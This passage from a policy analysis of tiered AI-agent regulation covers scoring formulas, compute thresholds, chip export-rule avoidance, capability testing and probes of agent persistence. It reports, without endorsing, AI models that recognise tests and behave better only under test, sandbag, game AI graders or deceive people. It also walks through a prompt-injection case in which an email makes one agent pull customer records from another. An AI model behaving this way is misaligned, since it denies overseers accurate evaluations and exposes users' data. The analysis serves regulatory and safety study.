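Changing the weights could put the operations agent first. If unattended work counted for 70% of the score and each other feature for 10%, the operations agent would score 1.7, the travel assistant 1.4 and the contract reader 1.3. But suppose another agent runs unattended for two days with a 32,000-token window and a calculator as its only tool. Its grades are 1, 1, 4 and 1, so it would score 3.1 with the same weights.

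No choice of weights solves this problem, because the calculator agent's grades are at least as high as the operations agent's on every row. Any rule under which a higher grade never lowers the result will rank the calculator agent at least as high. The scheme records that each agent has one tool but not what the tool can do, so no way of combining the grades can recover that information.

### Why averages of grades are unsound

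Tier numbers are ordinal, so they rank agents without measuring the distance between them. An average treats every step between tiers as equal, but on the row for unattended work, moving from tier 1 to tier 2 adds at most an hour, and moving to tier 3 adds at most another 23. On the row for self-modification, the same two steps go from no changes to editing notes, and then to rewriting the harness.

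A ranking by average can therefore depend on how the regulator numbers the tiers. The contract reader's average is 1.75, below the 2 of an agent that is in tier 2 on every row. If the regulator numbered the same four tiers 1, 2, 4 and 8, the contract reader would average 2.75 and rank above the other agent, which would still average 2. The highest-feature rule doesn't have this problem, but it assumes that tier 4 is equally serious on every row. In the illustrative scheme, that would make a very large context window as serious as the ability to change the model's parameters.

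OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system called AIVSS for flaws in AI agents. OWASP warns users not to average the scores of different flaws, because an average of ordinal values "has no meaningful interpretation". Yet the AIVSS formula adds up ten ordinal ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features including autonomy, tools, memory and self-modification. Memory that lasts for one session (0.5) plus a limited ability to switch identities (0.5) therefore counts as much as full freedom to act in critical systems without approval (1).

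A sum like this can still be useful if someone has checked it against outside evidence. AIVSS builds on CVSS, an older system for rating software flaws. Critics had called the CVSS formula unintuitive and unjustified. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues compared version 3 of the formula with the opinions of the experts who maintain it. Agreement with experts is a lower standard than agreement with records of actual harm, but a regulator could reasonably require at least that for a score that decides legal duties.

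Averages can also hide a serious risk among many small ones. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action an agent might take as a weighted average from 0 to 100. Under its sample cut-offs, an action is approved automatically below 30 and referred to a human above 60. Suppose an action has the maximum score on one of ten equally weighted dimensions and a tenth of the maximum on the other nine. Its average is 19, so the action would be approved automatically.

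To catch such cases, Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how concentrated the risk is, and they recommend a targeted review when a low average comes with high variance. This action scores 54 out of 100 for concentration. The review helps only if it takes priority over automatic approval. If it does, the decision in this case depends on the one high dimension, much as it would under a highest-feature rule.

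### A weighted score that includes impact

Better features can make a weighted score more useful. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for agents in banks:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is the greatest harm the agent could cause, from 1 to 10, and *A* is its autonomy, from 1 to 5. *T* is a score for its tools, with a maximum of 20. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads outside data adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. An agent needs a total of 15.2 for the middle tier and 28.5 for the top tier.

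One hypothetical agent indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. Its tool score would be 30 but is capped at 20. With an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1, it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, which puts it in the bottom tier.

The same formula ranks the three test agents sensibly. If the contract reader has an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 1, it scores 3.2. The travel assistant, with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1, scores 9.2. The operations agent, with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 4, scores 23.6 and is the only one in the middle tier. The command line contributes only 2 of those points, and the rest come from impact and autonomy. The formula works because someone has already judged how much harm the agent could do. If that person had rated the operations agent's impact 3 instead of 9, it would have tied with the travel assistant.

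The manager who owns the agent sets its impact score, and the bank's chief risk officer must countersign it. This seems reasonable inside a bank, but a regulator using the score would need to check those judgements, and one of the main reasons to use a proxy is to avoid that kind of work.

The number of tools alone can raise an agent's tier unless the rest of its score is low enough, although Narayanan and Nagaraj say they prove that it never can. An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 scores 9 without tools, in the bottom tier. Forty tools that read internal data would add 8 points and lift it to 17, in the middle tier. The weights also give those forty tools the same score as four that execute irreversible trades.

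### Features that change each other's effects

Features interact when the effect of one depends on another. Removing human approval makes the calculator agent slightly more dangerous and an agent with an administrator's command line much more dangerous. A sum can't represent this, because it adds the same amount for autonomy whatever tools the agent has.

OWASP recognises that an agent's features can make a software flaw worse. In its example, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. But the AIVSS formula adds the ten ratings, so full autonomy raises a flaw's score by the same amount in an agent with broad tools as in one with none.

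Multiplication can capture some interactions between features. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calculates risk as criticality × autonomy × permission × impact. If each factor ran from 1 to 4, the calculator agent might score 1 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, and the operations agent 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128. The calculator agent would score low despite its high autonomy because it has nothing important to act on. But multiplication assumes that a 4 is twice as much as a 2, while ordinal grades only show which is higher. Mistakenly grading one factor 1 instead of 4 would also cut the score by three-quarters.

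A regulator can avoid the arithmetic by asking questions in a fixed order. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, designed its SSVC method to turn qualitative inputs into decisions without an unjustified shift to numbers. OWASP's team is working on a version for agents. A very short version might ask whether the agent can make changes that nobody can undo, and then whether a person reviews those changes before they are made. This would put the operations agent in the high tier, but not the contract reader, travel assistant or calculator agent.

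Those two questions would miss an agent that steals data without changing anything. To catch such an agent, the regulator could add Willison's combination of private data, text from possible attackers and a way to send information out. This rule also requires all its conditions to be met, but it works much better than the one in the illustrative scheme because its conditions describe a specific way of causing harm. A sensible system could have several such rules and put an agent in the high tier if it met any one of them.

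Choosing the combinations is difficult. Ten yes-or-no features can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a regulator would have to decide which of them matter. Agents with a dangerous combination that nobody had thought of would stay in the low tier. A highest-feature rule would catch some of these agents, but it would also raise many more false alarms.

Another option is to keep the features separate. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent platform a profile on six axes, including security, tools and autonomy. The profiles showed that none of the eight platforms studied both ran on the user's own computer and had security fit for large companies, which a single score would have hidden. A profile is useful to someone choosing a platform, but a regulator still needs a rule to determine which duties apply.

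### Low-tier agents in a high-risk group

ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so a group of low-tier agents always gets a low tier. This is a mistake if the agents can do something together that none of them could do alone.

Suppose a company has one agent that looks up customer records for staff and another that answers emails from the public. The first can't contact anyone outside the company, and the second can't see the records. The company then lets the email agent ask the records agent for information. An attacker can now send an email that tells the email agent to request the records and include them in its reply. If each agent has one or two tools and works unattended for up to an hour, both are in tier 2 of the illustrative scheme. Treating the pair as a single agent wouldn't raise their tier, because together they would still have fewer than ten tools.

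Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that combining safe agents can produce an unsafe system. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*, *v* and *f*, and one rule: an agent or group with both *u* and *v* can reach *f*, which is forbidden. Let cl(*S*) be everything that a system starting with the capabilities in *S* can reach. Then:

- cl({*u*}) = {*u*}, so an agent with only *u* is safe
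- cl({*v*}) = {*v*}, so an agent with only *v* is safe
- cl({*u*, *v*}) = {*u*, *v*, *f*}, so the two together are not.

In the example, *u* is access to customer records, *v* is the ability to exchange emails with the public, and *f* is leaking the records to an attacker. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The practical contribution is a test for whether individually safe agents are unsafe as a group. A regulator or company first lists every minimal dangerous combination, meaning one that would become safe if any single capability were removed. The group is unsafe exactly when its members' combined capabilities include one of those combinations. Compiling the list can take a lot of computation, but checking each new group against it is quick.

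Spera also examined 900 runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6% included a step that needs several capabilities at once. This suggests such dependencies are common in ordinary work, though it doesn't show how often they make harm possible. The test assumes that agents can pool their capabilities, so it would overstate the risk from those that can't exchange information. It also requires a complete list of what each agent can do, which would be very hard to produce for an agent with a command line.

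ARC partly accounts for groups by scoring an agent's control over other agents. An agent that directs a fleet scores 3, which makes both the agent and its group high-risk. But neither the email agent nor the records agent directs the other.

Low-tier agents can also be affected by failures elsewhere. Narayanan and Nagaraj map which agents depend on which, and block every agent downstream of one that fails its tests. In their simulation of 17 agents, the failure of an agent that executes trades blocked six others, including one that only formats reports and has a risk score of 4.8. They add 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one, which raised the report formatter's score to 29.8, above the cut-off for the top tier. Its official tier didn't change. Keeping the tier separate from the adjusted score is sensible, because the agent is no more powerful than before, but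 its reports may now be wrong.

This method works only if at least one agent fails a test, but a group of agents can go wrong even when each one passes. Reid and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent without mentioning the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Each agent might do well in a test of its own job. Reid and colleagues conclude that governance has to cover the whole system, because some failures can't be traced to any one agent. In this case, a form that required the departure airport would have prevented the error.

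Adding a second agent to check the first may not solve the problem either. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A company that wants a lower tier because one agent reviews another's work should therefore have to show that the reviewer catches the important errors.

A regulator could require a company to reassess its agents as a group whenever it connects them, whether it connected them for convenience or split one agent into several to keep each in a low tier. This is feasible when one company runs all the agents. When agents from different companies interact on the open internet, each company knows only what its own agents can do, so nobody has the complete list of capabilities that Spera's test requires.

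## How numerical thresholds become outdated or are avoided

A company can design its product around a numerical threshold by splitting one agent into several that each stay in a low tier. Exact numbers make this easy because the developer knows precisely where to stop. A threshold can also fail when nobody is trying to avoid it, either because the number never tracked risk closely or because it once did so fairly well but technical progress has weakened the link.

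None of the laws and frameworks compared earlier limits how many tools an agent can use or how many hours it can run unattended, so there is no record of how well such limits work over time. The best evidence comes from two related cases, training compute, which has the longest history of any numerical proxy in AI law, and the US export rules for AI chips, under which a company redesigned its products to fall below a published limit.

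### The reasons for 10^25 and 10^26

A common rule of thumb, cited by Osogami, estimates training compute in advance as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 for presumed systemic risk but below the 10^26 that American lawmakers have preferred.

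The American figure, 10^26, appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, and in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, also uses it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that most supporters of SB 1047 saw 10^26 as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had found that models above that threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

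In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objected that none of the policies had justified its choice of threshold. She also argued that better data and training methods were letting small models overtake large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in compute is smaller because Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Llama-3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as many. Ranking the two models by compute therefore puts them in the wrong order, but both were below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the comparison doesn't show that the threshold missed a dangerous model.

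Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that the measure is crude. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls it "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and supports using it to select models for closer examination. Heim and Koessler also want it used only as a first filter, and they expect regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. Koessler and colleagues say compute should not set the conditions for going ahead with a risky activity.

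This is a reasonable defence, but it makes misses much more serious than false alarms. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter flags, but nobody is required to run those tests on a dangerous model that it misses.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

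Anthropic says many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26, which is a serious problem for a filter set at that figure. Under SB 53, a Claude model below 10^26 is not a "frontier model", even if it was among the most capable in the world when it came out. The disclosure is less of a problem for the EU's threshold of 10^25, because a model can be under 10^26 and still well over 10^25. But Anthropic doesn't say how much less its models used, so some could be close to the EU's threshold.

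Kaplan also says that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. Researchers working from public information evidently got the figure wrong, but a cloud provider that supplies the chips may be able to check it.

Several developments have weakened the link between training compute and capability:

- Developers have found more efficient training methods. Kaplan writes that such progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.
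- Models can do more of their computation while they work. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better the longer it "thought" about a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version that almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming.
- A developer can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how the student could stay below 10^25 operations and be nearly as capable as its teacher.
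- A company can start from somebody else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a threshold also counted the computation used to run a model, whether the model crossed it would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The same model could be in the lower tier for a customer who wants quick answers and in the higher tier for one who lets it run all night. Extra computation also helps only up to a point, since a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much.

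Even training compute is harder to define than it was. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on the first stage of training, 1 × 10^24 on later stages, and 2 × 10^24 on having another model write practice problems. The total is 9 × 10^24 without the practice problems and 1.1 × 10^25 with them, so the EU's presumption applies only if they count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. They expect some companies to exploit the ambiguity and keep their models just below the threshold.

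OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on a different number, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than compute does, because more efficient training lowers it. But as Kaplan says, it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which gave o1 much of its advantage.

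### How quickly a cut-off ages

If a frontier capability doubles every *d* months, it reaches a threshold *k* times its current level after *d* × log2(*k*) months. METR's latest doubling time for time horizons is about 3.6 months, down from the roughly seven months it first reported in 2025.

| Cut-off, relative to today's frontier | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
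| 4 times | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months |

At the faster rate, models that could manage 27-hour tasks in November 2026 would reach 108 hours around the end of June 2027 and 270 hours that November. If the true horizon were 2.3 times longer or shorter than today's estimate, these dates would move by only about four months. A change in the doubling time would matter more, and nobody can be sure that the current rate will last.

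Legislation is slow by comparison. The EU's duties for high-risk systems will start in December 2027, more than six years after the Commission proposed them. Even a legislature that needed only two years would have to set its threshold at about 100 times today's frontier for the frontier to reach it on the day the law took effect. The threshold would then be a task that takes a person 2,700 hours, well over a year of work, and testers could hardly pay people to do many tasks of that length to calibrate the scale.

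Compute thresholds become outdated as companies spend more and ordinary models exceed them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26. These forecasts may be too high if outside estimates of training compute are too high. More efficient training also lets stronger models stay below the thresholds. If efficiency triples every year, as in the example from Anthropic's scaling policy, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 25 months.

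Whether the growing number of models above the threshold is a problem depends on the threshold's purpose. If a law is meant to monitor only the few most advanced developers, a tier with 165 models is too big. But if models above 10^25 FLOP were dangerous in 2024, equally capable ones will generally be dangerous in 2028 too, unless society has become better at defending itself. In that case, the regulator needs more staff rather than a higher threshold. Epoch AI, which tracks the compute used for AI models, similarly says that regulators will have to either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

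### How Nvidia stayed below the chip limits

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its data rate was exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

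Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so lowering the data rate was enough to avoid it. Nvidia later did the same with its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | Performance score | Data exchange (GB per second) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
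|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the limit | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Below the limit | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the limit | Below the limits |

The H800's score was more than three times the limit, and the chip was good enough for the Chinese company DeepSeek to train its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

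The government revised the rule in October 2023, dropping the condition about data exchange so that a score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one large restricted chip with several small unrestricted ones. A lower band of restrictions began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

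Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It was much slower than the H800 at calculation, but its very fast memory made it useful for running already trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, though it relented later that year.

The limits had some effect, since each redesigned chip was worse than the original in at least one respect. But Nvidia could choose which property to sacrifice, and it chose one its customers could best do without. The revised measure lasted longer than the first because it targeted processing power, much of what customers were paying for. A limit is harder to avoid when complying with it makes the product less useful.

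### How an agent developer could stay under a limit

Most of the features in the illustrative four-tier scheme would be easier to adjust than a chip. The following methods are inferences from how agents work, not reported cases of a developer avoiding a legal limit.

**Merging tools.** An office assistant with 55 functions from six services is in tier 4 for tool count. Its developer could replace each service's functions with one tool that takes an operation's name as input, such as "create task" or "change deadline". The assistant would then have six tools and be in tier 2, although it could still do everything it did before. The change might take a programmer an afternoon. Cloudflare's two-tool server shows that the method works.

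A developer can avoid a tool-count threshold by splitting an agent. An agent with 12 tools is in tier 3, but if the developer divides those tools equally between two agents and gives each a tool for messaging the other, each agent has seven tools and is in tier 2. The pair may be slower and make more errors than the original because each agent sees only part of the work. A developer would probably accept that if tier 3 required an expensive audit.

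**Restarting a run.** If a law limited session length, a developer could have the harness end each session just before the limit, save the agent's notes and start another. Any drop in performance would depend on how much the agent carried over. In the EdgeBench comparison, restarts lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by about seven points, but they also deleted its files, which a developer avoiding a limit would keep.

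The illustrative scheme defines an unattended run as the work between two human interventions, so a developer cannot use automatic restarts to avoid the limit. A person would have to intervene, but the intervention could be trivial. An employee who had to click "continue" once an hour for each of 200 agents would have 18 seconds for each click, and these approvals would comply with the limit while providing almost no supervision.

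Regulators would often be unable to tell avoidance from ordinary engineering. Developers merge tools to save context, split agents to divide up long tasks and restart sessions when the context window fills. If an agent had nine tools, one under the limit for tier 2, a regulator could not tell from the number alone whether the developer had chosen it to stay under the limit.

### Rules against avoidance

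A law could define each measure so that rearranging the agent doesn't change it. It could count every operation that a tool offers. If a company splits an agent into several, the law could add up the tools and actions of all the agents the company runs for the same purpose. It could also treat an unattended run as continuing until a person has actually reviewed what the agent did. The 2023 chip rule took this approach with its performance density measure, which was designed to account for buyers combining small chips.

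These definitions are better than the simple ones, but applying each one requires judgement. No one can count the operations that a command line offers, and people may disagree about whether two agents serve the same purpose.

A broader clause could let the regulator disregard any arrangement made to get into a lower tier. Under a similar rule in EU tax law, authorities can ignore a company's arrangement if it has no valid commercial reason and one of its main purposes is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law. Cloudflare's two tools would easily pass an equivalent test for agents, because saving more than a million tokens of context is a strong commercial reason. Most developers would also have a commercial reason, so the clause would catch few of them.

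The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 operations is a more useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on motive. Fenwick suggests that a developer who trained a small student model to stay under the threshold might therefore gain nothing. The drawback is that a developer below the threshold can't be sure of staying in the lower tier. This seems acceptable if the regulator uses the power rarely and publishes its reasons.

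### Updating the number

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission's power to adapt the compute threshold also lets it add new benchmarks. In a framework for governments published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. At the current doubling time, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a cut-off could be far out of date even with annual reviews.

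Updating a threshold more often, or raising it automatically through a formula in the law, would not help much if the measure itself has become less informative. With compute, an agency would want a higher threshold to exclude routine models and a lower one to catch efficient models, but a single number can't do both. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even if experts updated a training compute threshold, it would become an increasingly poor proxy if capabilities keep coming from sources other than training compute.

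### Relative thresholds

Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone. If the tier covered the top 5% and developers released 200 models that year, it would contain ten of them, however powerful they were. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examines a similar rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Its median forecast is that the rule would newly cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, far fewer than a fixed threshold would.

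The drawback is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank. A model that could help someone attack a power grid in 2026 could still do so in 2028 if nobody had improved the defences, but by then it might have dropped out of the top 5%. The rule would also put ten models in the high tier even in a year when all 200 were harmless. A regulator could avoid the first problem by using rank to add models to the tier but removing them only after tests show that they are safe. The tier would then grow every year, which would bring back some of the workload that the relative threshold was meant to prevent.

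Relative thresholds also make planning harder, because a developer can't know its percentile until its competitors have released their models. Using the previous year's distribution would solve that, but the threshold would be a year old. A percentile also depends on what counts as a separate model. A company that released ten slightly different versions of the largest model could fill the top 5% and push its rivals into the lower tier.

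### Adding the size of the company

Some proposals combine compute with a company's finances. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on a developer's spending, because risky methods change faster than the list of companies that can afford to pursue them.

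A financial threshold is harder to avoid than a limit on tools, since a company that cut its research budget to escape regulation would fall behind. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October 2026 to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. He warned that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. A financial threshold meets part of this objection, because few start-ups earn $500 million from AI.

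But requiring both conditions creates the same kind of gap that Nvidia used. A small company that built a dangerous agent on someone else's model might meet neither. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and says that adding a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

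## Alternatives to tiers based on simple proxies

A threshold for dangerous capability would stay relevant when training methods change, but someone has to test each agent against it. Other proposals describe agents in more detail, measure how strongly they pursue goals, or regulate the companies that develop the models. Most of these need more information than a tool count does, so a regulator may still want a simple proxy to decide which agents to examine first.

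### Profiles instead of one tier

A profile keeps an agent's grades separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- autonomy, how far the agent acts without outside direction or control
- efficacy, how much it can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people
- goal complexity, how well it can divide a goal into subgoals and balance them
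- generality, how wide a range of tasks it can do.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), covered the framework's publication in the journal *Nature* in August 2026. In the 2025 paper, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
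| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, has the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it can't affect anything outside the game. Waymo's self-driving car is more autonomous than Claude and can do more physical harm, but it can only drive.

Profiles are most useful if each dimension leads to a different kind of duty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that highly autonomous agents may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override them. Agents with high efficacy need impact assessments, and those with complex goals need better ways of checking that they are doing what people intended. Generality affects whether one sector's regulator can handle the agent, so Waymo could answer mainly to a road-safety regulator, while Claude would need rules that apply across sectors. Because the grades aren't combined, the regulator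 wouldn't have to decide whether a 4 for autonomy is as serious as a 4 for generality.

The grades are hard to assign, though. The efficacy grade combines an agent's power to cause change (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with its environment (simulated, physical or "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people). An agent with constrained power over physical objects gets a 3, the same grade as one with comprehensive control of a simulation.

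The operations agent from the comparison of three invented agents runs a company's servers through an administrator's command line. It doesn't fit any of these environments, because it can delete a real database without going through a person but doesn't handle physical objects. If its power is comprehensive, it could get a 3, 4 or 5, depending on which environment the assessor picks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy grades as heuristics and say that all four dimensions still need validated measures. 凤凰网 adds that nobody has settled who should set the levels.

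### Evidence from the agent in use

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a profile made of claims that tests could disprove. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The profile describes one deployed agent, including its model, harness, tools and credentials, and states:

- its autonomy, from T0 (it can only read or suggest) to T4 (it acts within fixed limits, with no approval at the time)
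- the setting it is meant for, such as checking retail banking alerts
- which actions it may and may not take
- which controls contain it.

In one example, a T2 programming agent works on a bank's internal software. It may read code, run tests and propose changes, but a person must approve each change before it becomes part of the software. The agent may not release software or read passwords. The claim lasts for a month, or until the model, tools or controls change materially.

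Approval logs help determine an agent's autonomy tier. At T2, a person approves every material action, while at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If reviewers approve everything without reading it, the agent is T3 whatever its settings. To check for this, the bank can use the logs to see how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It can also plant wrong proposals, blocked before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

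The profile has minimum conditions, called floors, so good average results can't make up for a serious failure. A bank can't issue a profile for an agent that fails a safety floor, however well the agent does its ordinary work.

The proposal is still a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile profiles for real agents. They don't yet know which patterns in an approval log prove careful review, and the right standard may vary by field. The profile also leaves other frameworks to judge whether cybersecurity is adequate, and its ranking of actions by reversibility doesn't cover data theft. A bank would need a separate check for whether an agent has Willison's combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out.

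### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability test gives an agent tasks that resemble a dangerous activity, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, and records how many it completes. Such a test measures what a regulator wants to know more directly than any proxy does. It could identify a small model that is good at hacking even if its training compute was far below every legal threshold.

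The result depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the effect can be, although it tests agents in unfamiliar game-like environments and doesn't measure danger. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If a regulator had set the cut-off for a higher tier at 80%, the choice of harness would have decided the model's tier.

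Changing the harness raised the score more than changing the model did. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra had a few months earlier. Switching to the adapted harness added 29.7 points.

A model's test scores also depend on the settings used. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and were at least 96.7% with the adapted one. The Decoder reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official setup because that setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action.

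OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the harness, the technical setup around the model, as well as the model itself. ARC Prize defended its standard harness as the fair way to compare companies. Both are right, but a regulator assessing danger needs the best result more than the most comparable one, since a low score may only mean that the testers used a poor harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. A regulator could likewise require one test in the harness that the company deploys and another in the strongest harness that testers can build. The second test matters most if customers can put the model in their own harnesses.

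A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose an agent would take a harmful action in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see the harmful action in only 2% of scenarios.

Hsu and colleagues list how to keep models from recognizing tests as an open research question. They propose a hidden set of scenarios that changes regularly. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but it doesn't stop the model from noticing that a scenario is artificial. Mowshowitz warns that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about sandbagging, and that the model seems very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. These are a reviewer's impressions, not the results of a controlled experiment, but they are a reason to compare test results with records of real use.

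Tests can also create a bad incentive. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if regulation applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A regulator can avoid this by using something other than the test result to decide who must run the test.

### Measuring agency itself

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that most tests of agents mix up intelligence and agency. They would measure agency separately, on three dimensions:

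- preference rigidity, how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences across tasks
- independent operation, how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking people
- goal persistence, how far it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

The expenses agent whose hotel charge exceeded the nightly cap might respond in different ways at the same level of intelligence. With little independent operation, it asks the user what to do, and with more, it guesses. With very high goal persistence, it might split the charge into two smaller ones to get it through the system.

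Boddy and Joseph would measure the dimensions inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that estimates some property from them. For goal persistence, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Researchers run the model through scenarios with several steps in which it is more or less persistent.
2. They train a probe to tell the difference from the activations.
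3. While the agent works, the probe produces a score, which a controller compares with a target between −1 and 1.
4. If the score is too high, the controller shifts the activations in the direction that corresponds to less persistence.

The adjustment is *h* ← *h* + *αv*, where *h* is the activations at one layer of the model, *v* is the direction found by a probe, and *α* is the size of the shift. The controller changes *α* until the score reaches the target.

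If this method can be made to work, regulators could set limits for each sector or ban agents above a certain level, and insurers could charge more for agents with high scores. A very capable model could stay in use in a sensitive setting if its independence were reduced. Boddy and Joseph also expect internal measurements to be harder to fake than behaviour, which matters because earlier studies have found models that deceived people or underperformed on purpose.

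However, they report no experiments. The method builds on research that used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. It is an open question whether probes can also read and change an agent's persistence over hundreds of actions.

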